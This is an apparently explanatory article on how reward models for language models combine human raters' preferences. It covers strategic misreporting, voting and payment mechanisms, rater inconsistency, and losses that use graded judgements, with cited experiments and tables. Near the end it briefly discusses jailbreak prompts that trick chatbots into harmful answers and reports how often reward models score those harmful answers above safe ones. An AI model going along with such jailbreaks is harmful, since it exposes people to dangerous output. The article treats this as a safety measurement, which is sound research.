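The two raters who like B's mixture find A useless, so they could respond by raising their scores for C from 3 to 10, and C would win with 50. The first four could then accept B as a compromise and give it 10 as well, and B would win with 55. The result depends as much on who anticipated whom as on how much anyone values the responses. Relative utilitarianism limits the effect of strategic scoring by fixing everyone's range, but raters still have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the table at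 the start of this section, the screen-reader users could lower their score for B from 0.1 to 0, which would turn B's win into a three-way tie.

Raters can also manipulate rules based on rankings. Plurality selects A in the savings example, but the two raters who like B's mixture prefer C to A. If they claimed that C was their favourite, C would win by five votes to four. Raters can manipulate Borda too, as the colour example showed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters who understand the rule may have reasons to steer the model, so developers should design data collection with those incentives in mind.

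The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that the problem is general. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard extends this to scores. With only two options, majority voting avoids the problem because a rater can do no better than vote for her favourite.

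That solution works for a single pair, but a reward model learns from many pairs at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can manipulate existing methods even when they give only binary labels. One such method learns a separate reward function from each rater's labels and then maximizes a cautious estimate of total welfare. In the paper's worst case, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others labels as if she cared intensely about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. This gives her so much influence that the trained model can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

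Preventing manipulation completely can also reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, a method that never lets a rater gain by misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed options, and in both cases the other raters may get almost nothing.

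One proposed compromise replaces the average with a median. The developer fits a separate model to each rater's labels, takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature, and trains the language model to do well even if these estimates are somewhat wrong. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. Raters can still gain a little by misreporting, but the gain shrinks as each rater supplies more labels. This guarantee assumes that the language model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail.

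### Charging for strength

Another remedy is to make strong reports expensive. Under quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl developed in the 2010s, people buy votes, and $x$ votes cost $x^2$. Suppose a rater values one response $v$ more than another and believes that each vote has a probability $q$ of deciding the result. Her expected gain is

$$q\,v\,x - x^2$$

which is largest at $x = qv/2$. The number of votes she buys is therefore proportional to the strength of her preference. If the raters in the antidepressant example bought one vote per unit of utility, the seven who prefer A would buy one vote each and the other three would buy eight each. B would win by 24 votes to 7, as it does when we add up the utilities. The price discourages bluffing, because a rater who mildly prefers A would have to pay 64 to match one of B's supporters.

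This works if everyone has the same belief about the chance of deciding the result, and if raters don't cooperate. Eight friends who buy one vote each pay 8 in total, while one person pays 64 for eight votes. It also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, which brings back the problem of comparing people. Peitler and Schlag give an example in which a single price replaces separate prices for students and adults. The students lose $7,500 in benefits and the adults gain $18,750, so the single price is better when benefits are measured in money. When each group's utility runs from 0 to 1, the students lose about 0.19 and the adults gain about 0.08, so separate prices are better if the groups are equally large.

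If raters spent tokens from equal budgets instead of money, wealthy raters could not buy more influence. Each rater would have to spend fewer tokens on some prompts to spend more on others. But this treats raters as if they all had the same total stake in the set of prompts, which is again a form of rescaling.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design a payment scheme for reward-model training in which each rater divides 100% between the responses instead of picking one. They give an example of how a rater could manipulate the result. One rater favours the first response by 60% to 40%, while all the others favour the second by 80% to 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest share that anyone gives each response and rescales the results, so honest reports give the first response one third. If the lone rater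 claims 87% to 13% instead, the result becomes the 60% to 40% split she wanted, no matter how many other raters there are.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm she does to the others. The developer picks the division $p^*$ with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and charges rater $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p^*) - \min_p \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

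where $P_j$ is the report of rater $j$ and $d$ measures distance. The first sum is how far the others end up from the result, and the second is how far they would have been if rater $i$ had not taken part.

This invented example uses squared distance, which is simpler than the measures Park and colleagues use. Two raters want the first response to have a share of 0.2, and a third wants 0.6.

| Third rater's report | Combined share | Her distance from it | Her charge | Her total loss |
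|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

A rater who exaggerates brings the result closer to what she wants, but her charge rises by more than she gains. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best for the rater under this scheme, whatever the others report.

The proof assumes that raters care only about their payment and the distance between the combined result and their own opinion, and that one unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to all of them. So the scheme gives raters a reason to be honest, but it assumes that their reported strengths are comparable. A screen-reader user who can't use a table and someone who finds it slightly ugly may both honestly report 90% to 10%, and the rule treats them alike. The scheme also requires an institution that can charge raters. Park and colleagues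 suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company by reducing raters' pay. Their main experiments did not test the payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and chose the median partly for that reason.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions older schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. These schemes can encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers, but they don't give raters a common unit for preference strength.

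The risk that raters will exaggerate their preferences depends on who they are. A contractor paid by the hour may not care which response wins. Users who label responses in a product they rely on, and members of the public invited to decide how a model should behave, have more reason to exaggerate.

### Do raters repeat their own ratings?

Even raters who try to be honest may not report strength reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, both on scales up to 100. The researchers counted two such ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

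| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs of ratings | Share of all pairs | Share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Both rows need careful interpretation. In PRISM, the median rater was much less consistent than the dataset as a whole, which suggests that a few people supplied many of the consistent pairs and that the typical rater's figure is based on very few pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, so raters could reasonably score them differently. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 70.8% of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

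In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as answers with no real preference behind them. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers had selected these cases for their large differences, so the percentages describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

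It is harder to tell whether different raters use a scale in the same way. If one rater uses only the scores from 40 to 60 and another uses 0 to 100, the second has five times as much influence on a sum, even if they care equally. A developer could rescale each rater's scores by that rater's range over many prompts, but this would also erase any real difference in how much the two care. Checking whether raters repeat their answers can't reveal the problem, or show that they interpret "helpful" differently, because each rater may be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from survey research that raters may interpret the word differently, but they don't measure how often this happens among raters of AI responses.

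Binary labels can hide changes in a rater's scores, so these results don't show that binary labels are more reliable. If a rater gives two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, her binary label stays the same. A swing from 100 to 0 would probably reverse the label too. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test how often either happens. They do cite a 1971 finding that people may choose one option in a direct comparison yet give the other a higher number. So a rater's binary label and ratings can disagree, and it isn't obvious which to trust.

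### The case for binary labels

The best argument for binary labels is that a developer usually can't tell a strong preference from a habit of giving high ratings, an exaggeration or a passing mood. This holds even if some people do care more than others. A binary label leaves no room for these distortions on a single pair, since every rater has the same two answers and gains nothing by answering dishonestly.

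For a single pair, relative utilitarianism gives the same result as a majority vote if the two responses set the scale. Each rater who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one response and 0 to the other, so adding the scores counts the votes. A developer can therefore defend majority labels as a way of adding preferences that gives every rater the same range on every pair, and not only as a shortcut that ignores intensity.

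The drawback of that equal range appears in the antidepressant example, where seven mild preferences outweigh three strong ones. The argument is also weaker when a reward model learns from many pairs, because raters can then gain influence through the pattern of their labels, as Kleine Buening and colleagues showed. It is weakest where the developer has evidence about the stakes that doesn't depend on anyone's reported scores. For example, a developer can check whether a screen reader can read a table, without asking the user how many points that is worth.

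## How can graded judgements be used to train a reward model?

To use grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", a developer has to turn them into numbers that affect training, usually by changing the loss. Researchers have proposed several losses, and a reward model learns something different from each. Most of them use the grade to weight each pair of responses, which is different from weighting each rater's opinion.

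### One pair under six losses

Suppose a rater grades response A "much better" than B. We can code this as a strength of $m = 3$, with 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". The reward model currently scores A one point above B, so the gap $s = r_A - r_B$ is 1.

Plain Bradley–Terry training does not use the grade. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, or 0.31, and would be the same if the rater had chosen "slightly better".

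*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of its language models, subtracts a margin that grows with the grade:

$$-\log\sigma(s - m)$$

With a margin of 3, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 2.13. A pair graded "much better" needs a gap of 4 to get the same loss as a gap of 1 without a margin, so the model learns to score such responses further apart.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by the strength instead:

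$$-m\log\sigma(s)$$

This gives a loss of 0.94, the same as including the pair in the training data three times. The scaled loss doesn't require any particular gap between the two rewards. The grade matters when two pairs conflict, for example because the better response is the longer one in one pair and the shorter one in the other. If the model can't fit both, the pair with the stronger grade affects the compromise more.

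Soft labels treat the grade as a probability $p$ that A is better:

$$-p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with soft labels of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". With a 95% label, the loss is smallest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and it rises again if the gap grows further. For "slightly better", at 75%, the best gap is 1.10. Soft labels therefore set a target for the gap, whereas a margin only sets a minimum that the model should exceed comfortably.

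Both methods require the developer to choose numbers for the grades, and nothing in the data says that "much better" should mean a margin of 3 or a probability of 95%. Afsharrad and colleagues propose to learn the numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The method places thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ along the line of possible gaps, with matching negative thresholds for preferences in the other direction. The probability of grade $k$ in A's favour is

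$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

where the first term is 1 for the top grade. The loss is $-\log P(k)$ for the grade the rater gave, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores.

Suppose the thresholds are currently 0.2, 1 and 2. At a gap of 1, the model gives "much better" a probability of 27%, "better" 23% and "slightly better" 19%, and the remaining 31% covers ties and preferences for B. The loss for "much better" is 1.31. For this top grade, the formula is the same as the margin loss with a margin of 2, except that the margin comes from the data. For "better", the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.5, midway between two thresholds, and rises as the gap widens or narrows from there.

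The sizes of these losses are hard to compare directly. Training responds to the push, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap widens:

| Loss for a pair graded "much better" | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 95% | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
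| Ordinal, top threshold at 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

When the two responses' scores differ by 1, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of about the same size. At a gap of 4, the scaled loss's gradient is almost zero, but the margin loss's gradient is still as large as that of plain training at a gap of 1. Training on the soft label now reduces the gap.

Regression on ratings trains the model to predict the score a rater gives to a single response. The loss is the squared error, $(r(y) - \text{rating})^2$. If a rater gives A 4 and B 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model predicts 3 and 2, the total loss is 2. The model learns how good each response is as well as the gap between them. Wang and colleagues describe the predictions as well calibrated, with 4 meaning perfectly helpful, but their best Bradley–Terry model's scores on a benchmark ranged from −33.50 to 2.65.

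### Margins, scaling and ratings in practice

*Llama 2* compared two sizes of margin with no margin on Meta's own helpfulness test set. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs that raters found easy to separate, but it also pushed scores towards two extremes. Both effects were stronger with the larger margin. Extreme scores can matter later, because the language model's probabilities depend exponentially on the scores.

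*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a margin based on an estimate of preference strength instead of the rater's grade. Adding this margin to all the data improved the reward model. But on the 10% of pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly, since the two responses in each pair already differed a lot. Soft labels helped more on these pairs, and combining them with the margin was particularly effective.

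Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin's benefit shrank as the training data grew. One possible reason is that a reward model can infer some preference strengths from the pattern of binary labels across many pairs. Meta's raters also improved some of the chosen responses by editing them, which gave the reward model rankings of three responses instead of two.

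These reports don't show which loss uses grades best, because they differ in data and models. In 2024, HelpSteer2-Preference provided a controlled comparison, using a dataset with both ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response.

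| Training method | Overall | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than plain training. The margin left the overall score unchanged because a gain of about four points on safety offset losses elsewhere. All the methods that used strengths or ratings did worse than plain training on reasoning, which covers maths and code. Regression and the scaled loss performed about equally, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded. Training on ratings first and then on graded comparisons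 gave the best result, so the two formats seem to contain partly different information.

The evidence for scaling over plain training is modest. The results give one score per method, without an uncertainty estimate. When Wang and colleagues used the same three pairwise losses for DPO, the resulting language models scored almost the same on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by another language model. They scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points. Using a reward model with a different reinforcement-learning method raised the score to 85.0.

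HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) adopted the scaled loss based on that comparison, which it did not repeat. Reward models trained on parts of the new dataset reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder benchmarks. With the same starting model, the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data gave 77.3% and 68.6%. This gain shows the value of the new data but is little evidence about the loss. Wang and colleagues also moved away from RewardBench, partly because it contains clues unrelated to quality. In its maths problems, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently.

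### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression on both HelpSteer datasets with three smaller language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. They compared it with margins, scaling and soft labels on RewardBench and RM-Bench, so the two datasets, three models and two benchmarks gave 12 settings. They also tried an asymmetric version, which learns separate thresholds for preferences in each direction, and an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of.

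Averaging their published scores over the six combinations of dataset and model gives:

| Method | Average on RM-Bench | Average on RewardBench | Settings with the best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

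The symmetric version did best on average, beating the next-best method by about one to two points on each benchmark, but it wasn't reliably better. With Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it scored 76.8% on RewardBench, against 80.7% for soft labels. The other two methods with learned thresholds did no better overall than margins or scaling, so learning thresholds isn't enough by itself. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the symmetric version's success to human preferences being symmetric, meaning that "A is much better" and "B is much better" express the same strength of preference. Having half as many thresholds to learn may also have helped.

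This comparison has no plain Bradley–Terry baseline, so it can't show how much any of the methods gained from the grades. A separate analysis of one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer2, does include that baseline. The symmetric model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the plain one made 433. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response above the better one by 3.83 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the symmetric model. Some of that difference could come from a narrower range of scores overall, because Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds, which also discourages wide gaps between scores. Without the penalty, a model that orders every training example correctly could keep reducing its loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores and thresholds together.

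The symmetric model also learned to predict preference strength to some extent. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained with the other losses. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time, little better than the 14% expected from random guessing.

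It is unclear how much the precise grades matter for accuracy. When the researchers corrupted the labels by shifting every grade by one level, the symmetric model's average on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean data. They attribute this to the learned thresholds, which can adjust to a consistent shift. RewardBench may also mainly test whether a model has learned which response is better, which most of the shifted grades would still show.

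### Inferring strength from indirect signals

*ResponseRank* uses a signal that tends to be higher when a preference is stronger, such as agreement between raters or response speed, so it doesn't have to assign a number to each grade. Because response times also depend on how fast each rater works, the method groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one rater, and ranks them by strength only within each group.

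The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. Suppose a rater made two comparisons, the first with a stronger preference than the second, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the score gaps in favour of the responses she chose. The probability of the correct ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which always ranks last. Both real gaps should be positive to rank above it, so the model learns the direction of each preference as well as its relative strength. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.53. Plain Bradley–Terry training would give a total loss of 0.44 in both cases. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the same as in plain Bradley–Terry training, so the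 developer can mix in pairs with no strength signal.

In simulations where the true utilities were known, the method matched the accuracy of plain training using 61% to 83% of the data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the utility gaps more accurately.

The researchers also ran a test with real raters' judgements, from the MultiPref dataset. They trained 30 times with different splits of the data and measured accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Ranking pairs by how much their four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over plain training, and matched the plain model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking pairs by the raters' stated strength of preference raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

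Stated strength had some disadvantages in this test. MultiPref has only two grades, "slight" and "clear", the method can learn strength only from groups that contain both, and self-reports are noisy. Even with random strength rankings, the method beat the main plain baseline on MultiPref's own test pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. This suggests that some of the benefit on MultiPref's pairs came from the ranking loss itself.

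Agreement is also a poor measure of preference intensity. A pair ranks as a stronger preference if all four raters slightly prefer A than if three strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B. The signal that worked best on real data therefore measures the size of the majority more than how much anyone cares. It may have helped because unanimous labels are more likely to be right, which is useful for predicting a benchmark's correct answers but doesn't help a minority with strong preferences.

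### Why these losses need not give an intensity-weighted choice

None of the losses includes a term for the rater who gave the grade. Whether a loss adds up the intensities of different raters' preferences depends on how the developer handles multiple grades for the same pair.

Suppose three raters think A slightly better than B, and two think B much better than A. Adding the strengths gives 3 for A and 6 for B. If the developer keeps the five grades as separate training examples and the reward model can set the gap freely, the losses lead to different winners:

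| Loss | Fitted gap, A minus B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | +0.41 | A |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | +0.40 | A |
| Scaled by 1 and 3 | −0.69 | B |
| Soft labels of 75% and 95% | −0.12 | B |
| Ordinal, thresholds fixed at 0.2, 1 and 2 | −0.63 | B |

With the scaled loss, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two total strengths, here $\ln(3/6)$, so for a single pair this loss selects the same response as adding up the grades. The margin loss gives almost the same result as ignoring the grades, because the size of the gradient from one label can never exceed 1. When the two scores are equal, that size is 0.73 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, so two strong preferences cannot outweigh three slight ones.

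Even the scaled loss may not rank responses by total strength when there are more than two. In the savings example, suppose raters call a utility gap of 1 "slightly better", a gap of 2 or 3 "better" and a gap of 6 or more "much better". C beats A by a total strength of 13 to 8 and beats B by 9 to 8, but the fitted model scores B above C by 0.01. This happens because the loss fits each response's share of the total strength on a pair, not the difference in strength, and B's share against A (9 of 13) is larger than C's (13 of 21).

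In the HelpSteer datasets, the losses are not computed from all five grades. Filtering keeps the three slight preferences for A and discards the two strong preferences. The pair enters training as "A slightly better", so all of the losses favour A. A larger weight on a pair in these datasets means that the three raters with the most similar grades gave strong grades on average, so it can't show that a minority cared more than the majority.

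The weights can also depend on which company managed the raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in either direction, while grades for multilingual prompts cluster around the middle of the scale. Different companies managed the two sets of raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. If the first explanation is right, raters' scales differ between workforces as well as between individuals, and the scaled loss gives some pairs more influence because of how a company trained its raters.

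Regression on ratings comes closest to a weighted-sum rule. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating, so a model trained on every rater's separate ratings would rank responses by their average rating, provided the same people rated them all. If the utilities in the savings example were used as ratings, the model would score C at 5.3, B at 3.4 and A at 2.2, and select C. But the HelpSteer2 ratings were also filtered to keep only the three closest scores, so a model trained on them learns the average of the raters who agreed most.

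### Combining people by a stated rule

A developer can instead model each person separately and combine the models openly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that first learns a few reward functions from many people's labels. Each person's own reward model is a weighted sum of these shared functions, so adding a new person means learning only a few weights. When a user asks a question, the language model produces several candidate responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

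Freedman tried this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose preferences depended on six moral concerns such as equality, loyalty and authority. The system estimated each person's weights from 20 comparisons. The estimated models ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs in the same way as the true ones. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. For juries drawn from all three centuries, the most frequent winners in 200 random draws were:

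| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Response 6 | Response 6 | Response 8 | Response 8 |
| Marriage | Response 4 | Response 4 | Response 6 | Response 6 |
| Witchcraft | Response 3 | Response 3 | Response 3 | Response 3 |

When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule mattered more for mixed juries, which fits the idea that it matters most when people disagree. Freedman wrote the moral weights by hand and used only three questions, so the experiment shows how the system works but not how often real people would produce such conflicts.

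These juries also ignore intensity, because the voting rule uses only their rankings. A developer could add up the personal scores instead, as Shirali and colleagues do when they average reward models for different types of rater. But scores fitted to binary labels reflect intensity only to the extent that a rater's consistency does. Personal models trained on grades or ratings would capture intensity more directly, though raters' scales would still be difficult to compare.

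Other methods give raters different weights without modelling how much they care. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to those it judges unreliable. On MultiPref, which has 227 raters, it raised the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 39.3% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model acts as judge. It treated a large group of raters as reliable and discounted the labels of a smaller group. Discounting those labels helps if the raters were careless, but not if they wanted something different.

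*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies weights before training, when the developer chooses which human labels to collect. The developer can afford only some human labels, and an AI model supplies the rest. Based on stated priorities, more human labeling effort goes to preferences that the AI labels capture poorly or that the developer considers more important. Training then uses ordinary DPO on both kinds of label, so the priorities affect the result only through the choice of data.

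*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines grades from several raters on several criteria into one soft label. It first turns each grade into a range that represents the rater's uncertainty. "A is clearly better" becomes 0.8 to 1.0, "A is slightly better" 0.6 to 0.8, a tie 0.4 to 0.6, and so on down to 0.0 to 0.2 for "B is clearly better".

For each criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, the method then computes a consensus grade. It starts from the median grade and repeatedly recalculates a weighted average, giving less weight, or none, to raters far from the current consensus. Next it ranks the raters by how close they are to that consensus and takes a second weighted average of their original grades. A curve with two adjustable settings determines each rater's weight from her rank.

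For the five raters above, the midpoint of the range is 0.7 for each of the three who slightly prefer A and 0.1 for each of the two who strongly prefer B. The equal-weight average is 0.46, which favours B. The median is 0.7, so the two B supporters are furthest from the consensus. If the curve gives them a quarter of the total weight, the average becomes 0.55, which favours A. They still affect the label, unlike in the HelpSteer procedure, but their weight depends on how far they are from the other raters and not on how much is at stake for them.

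The last step combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which raters agree more, as measured by weighted kappa. In the antidepressant example, suppose the consensus label, where anything above 0.5 favours A, is 0.7 for helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.6, and 0.2 for harmlessness, with a kappa of 0.2. Helpfulness then gets three quarters of the weight and the final label is about 0.58, so A wins. With equal weights, the label would be 0.45 and B would win. Harmlessness counts for less here because the raters disagree about it more, but that disagreement could be a reason for more caution.

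Pan and colleagues use the final number as the soft label in DPO. They tested the method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a version of MultiPref with language models as raters, and report that it beat variants of DPO and other ways of combining preferences. For pairs on which raters agreed, they measured how often the trained model preferred the right response. For disputed pairs, they gave the highest score to a model that assigned each response a probability of 50%. By that measure, a model that correctly favoured the response with the higher total utility would score worse than one that favoured neither.

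## What happens to reward models when raters disagree?

If raters split evenly between two responses, a reward model that gives each response a single score should score both about the same. But in tests on human labels, reward models often favour one response almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

### Disputed pairs in human data

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) released the individual judgements in two datasets that had previously been available only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and graded their preference as slight or significant, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper counted a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

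A pair is disputed here if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the pairs that NVIDIA had filtered out.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read samples of disputed pairs and marked every cause that seemed to apply. The most common were:

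| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. The evidence supports this, though the researchers had to infer the causes and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58). Errors also contributed to nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, where some raters may have missed something.

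The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings. Its predictions for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 when raters had significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters had called a tie. Disagreement therefore reduced the gap a little, but the model still scored disputed pairs more like agreed preferences than like ties.

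The study also tested part of the voting rule by comparing majority labels with pooled ones. Pooling made the Bradley–Terry models less confident overall. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average probability they gave to the response they favoured fell from 79% to 67%. But pooling did not make it easier to identify disputed pairs from the models' score gaps. The study measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The MultiPref models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with pooled labels, and the HelpSteer2 models scored 0.482 and 0.489.

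In the antidepressant example, the pooled labels could match the raters' split exactly because nothing else affected the two scores. A trained reward model has to predict how raters will divide over responses it has never seen. Even when it predicts correctly, a small gap between two scores can mean either that raters disagree about which response is better or that they find the two about equally good.

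Large reward models still had this problem. On MultiPref, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.494 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 0.400. Both models date from 2024, so their scores may not reflect how current reward models perform.

Language models used as benchmark judges had the same weakness. With the judging instructions from Arena Hard, a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed about whether an assistant should have refused a request, the judge favoured the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A method may therefore score well with such a judge only because its responses match the judge's preferences where raters disagree.

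### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model predicts an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, and the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

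where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $a$'s average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the formula gives 92%. If both spreads are 2, it gives 64%. A second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. In both versions, the spread represents differences between raters or between the criteria they apply, so it does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

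They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers did not tell the reward model which instruction each rater had followed. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses rather than from this hidden difference in instructions. For the simpler version of the method, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the instructions.

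The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. In the table below, a cautious score is the first percentile of the predicted range rather than its average.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
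|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using the cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
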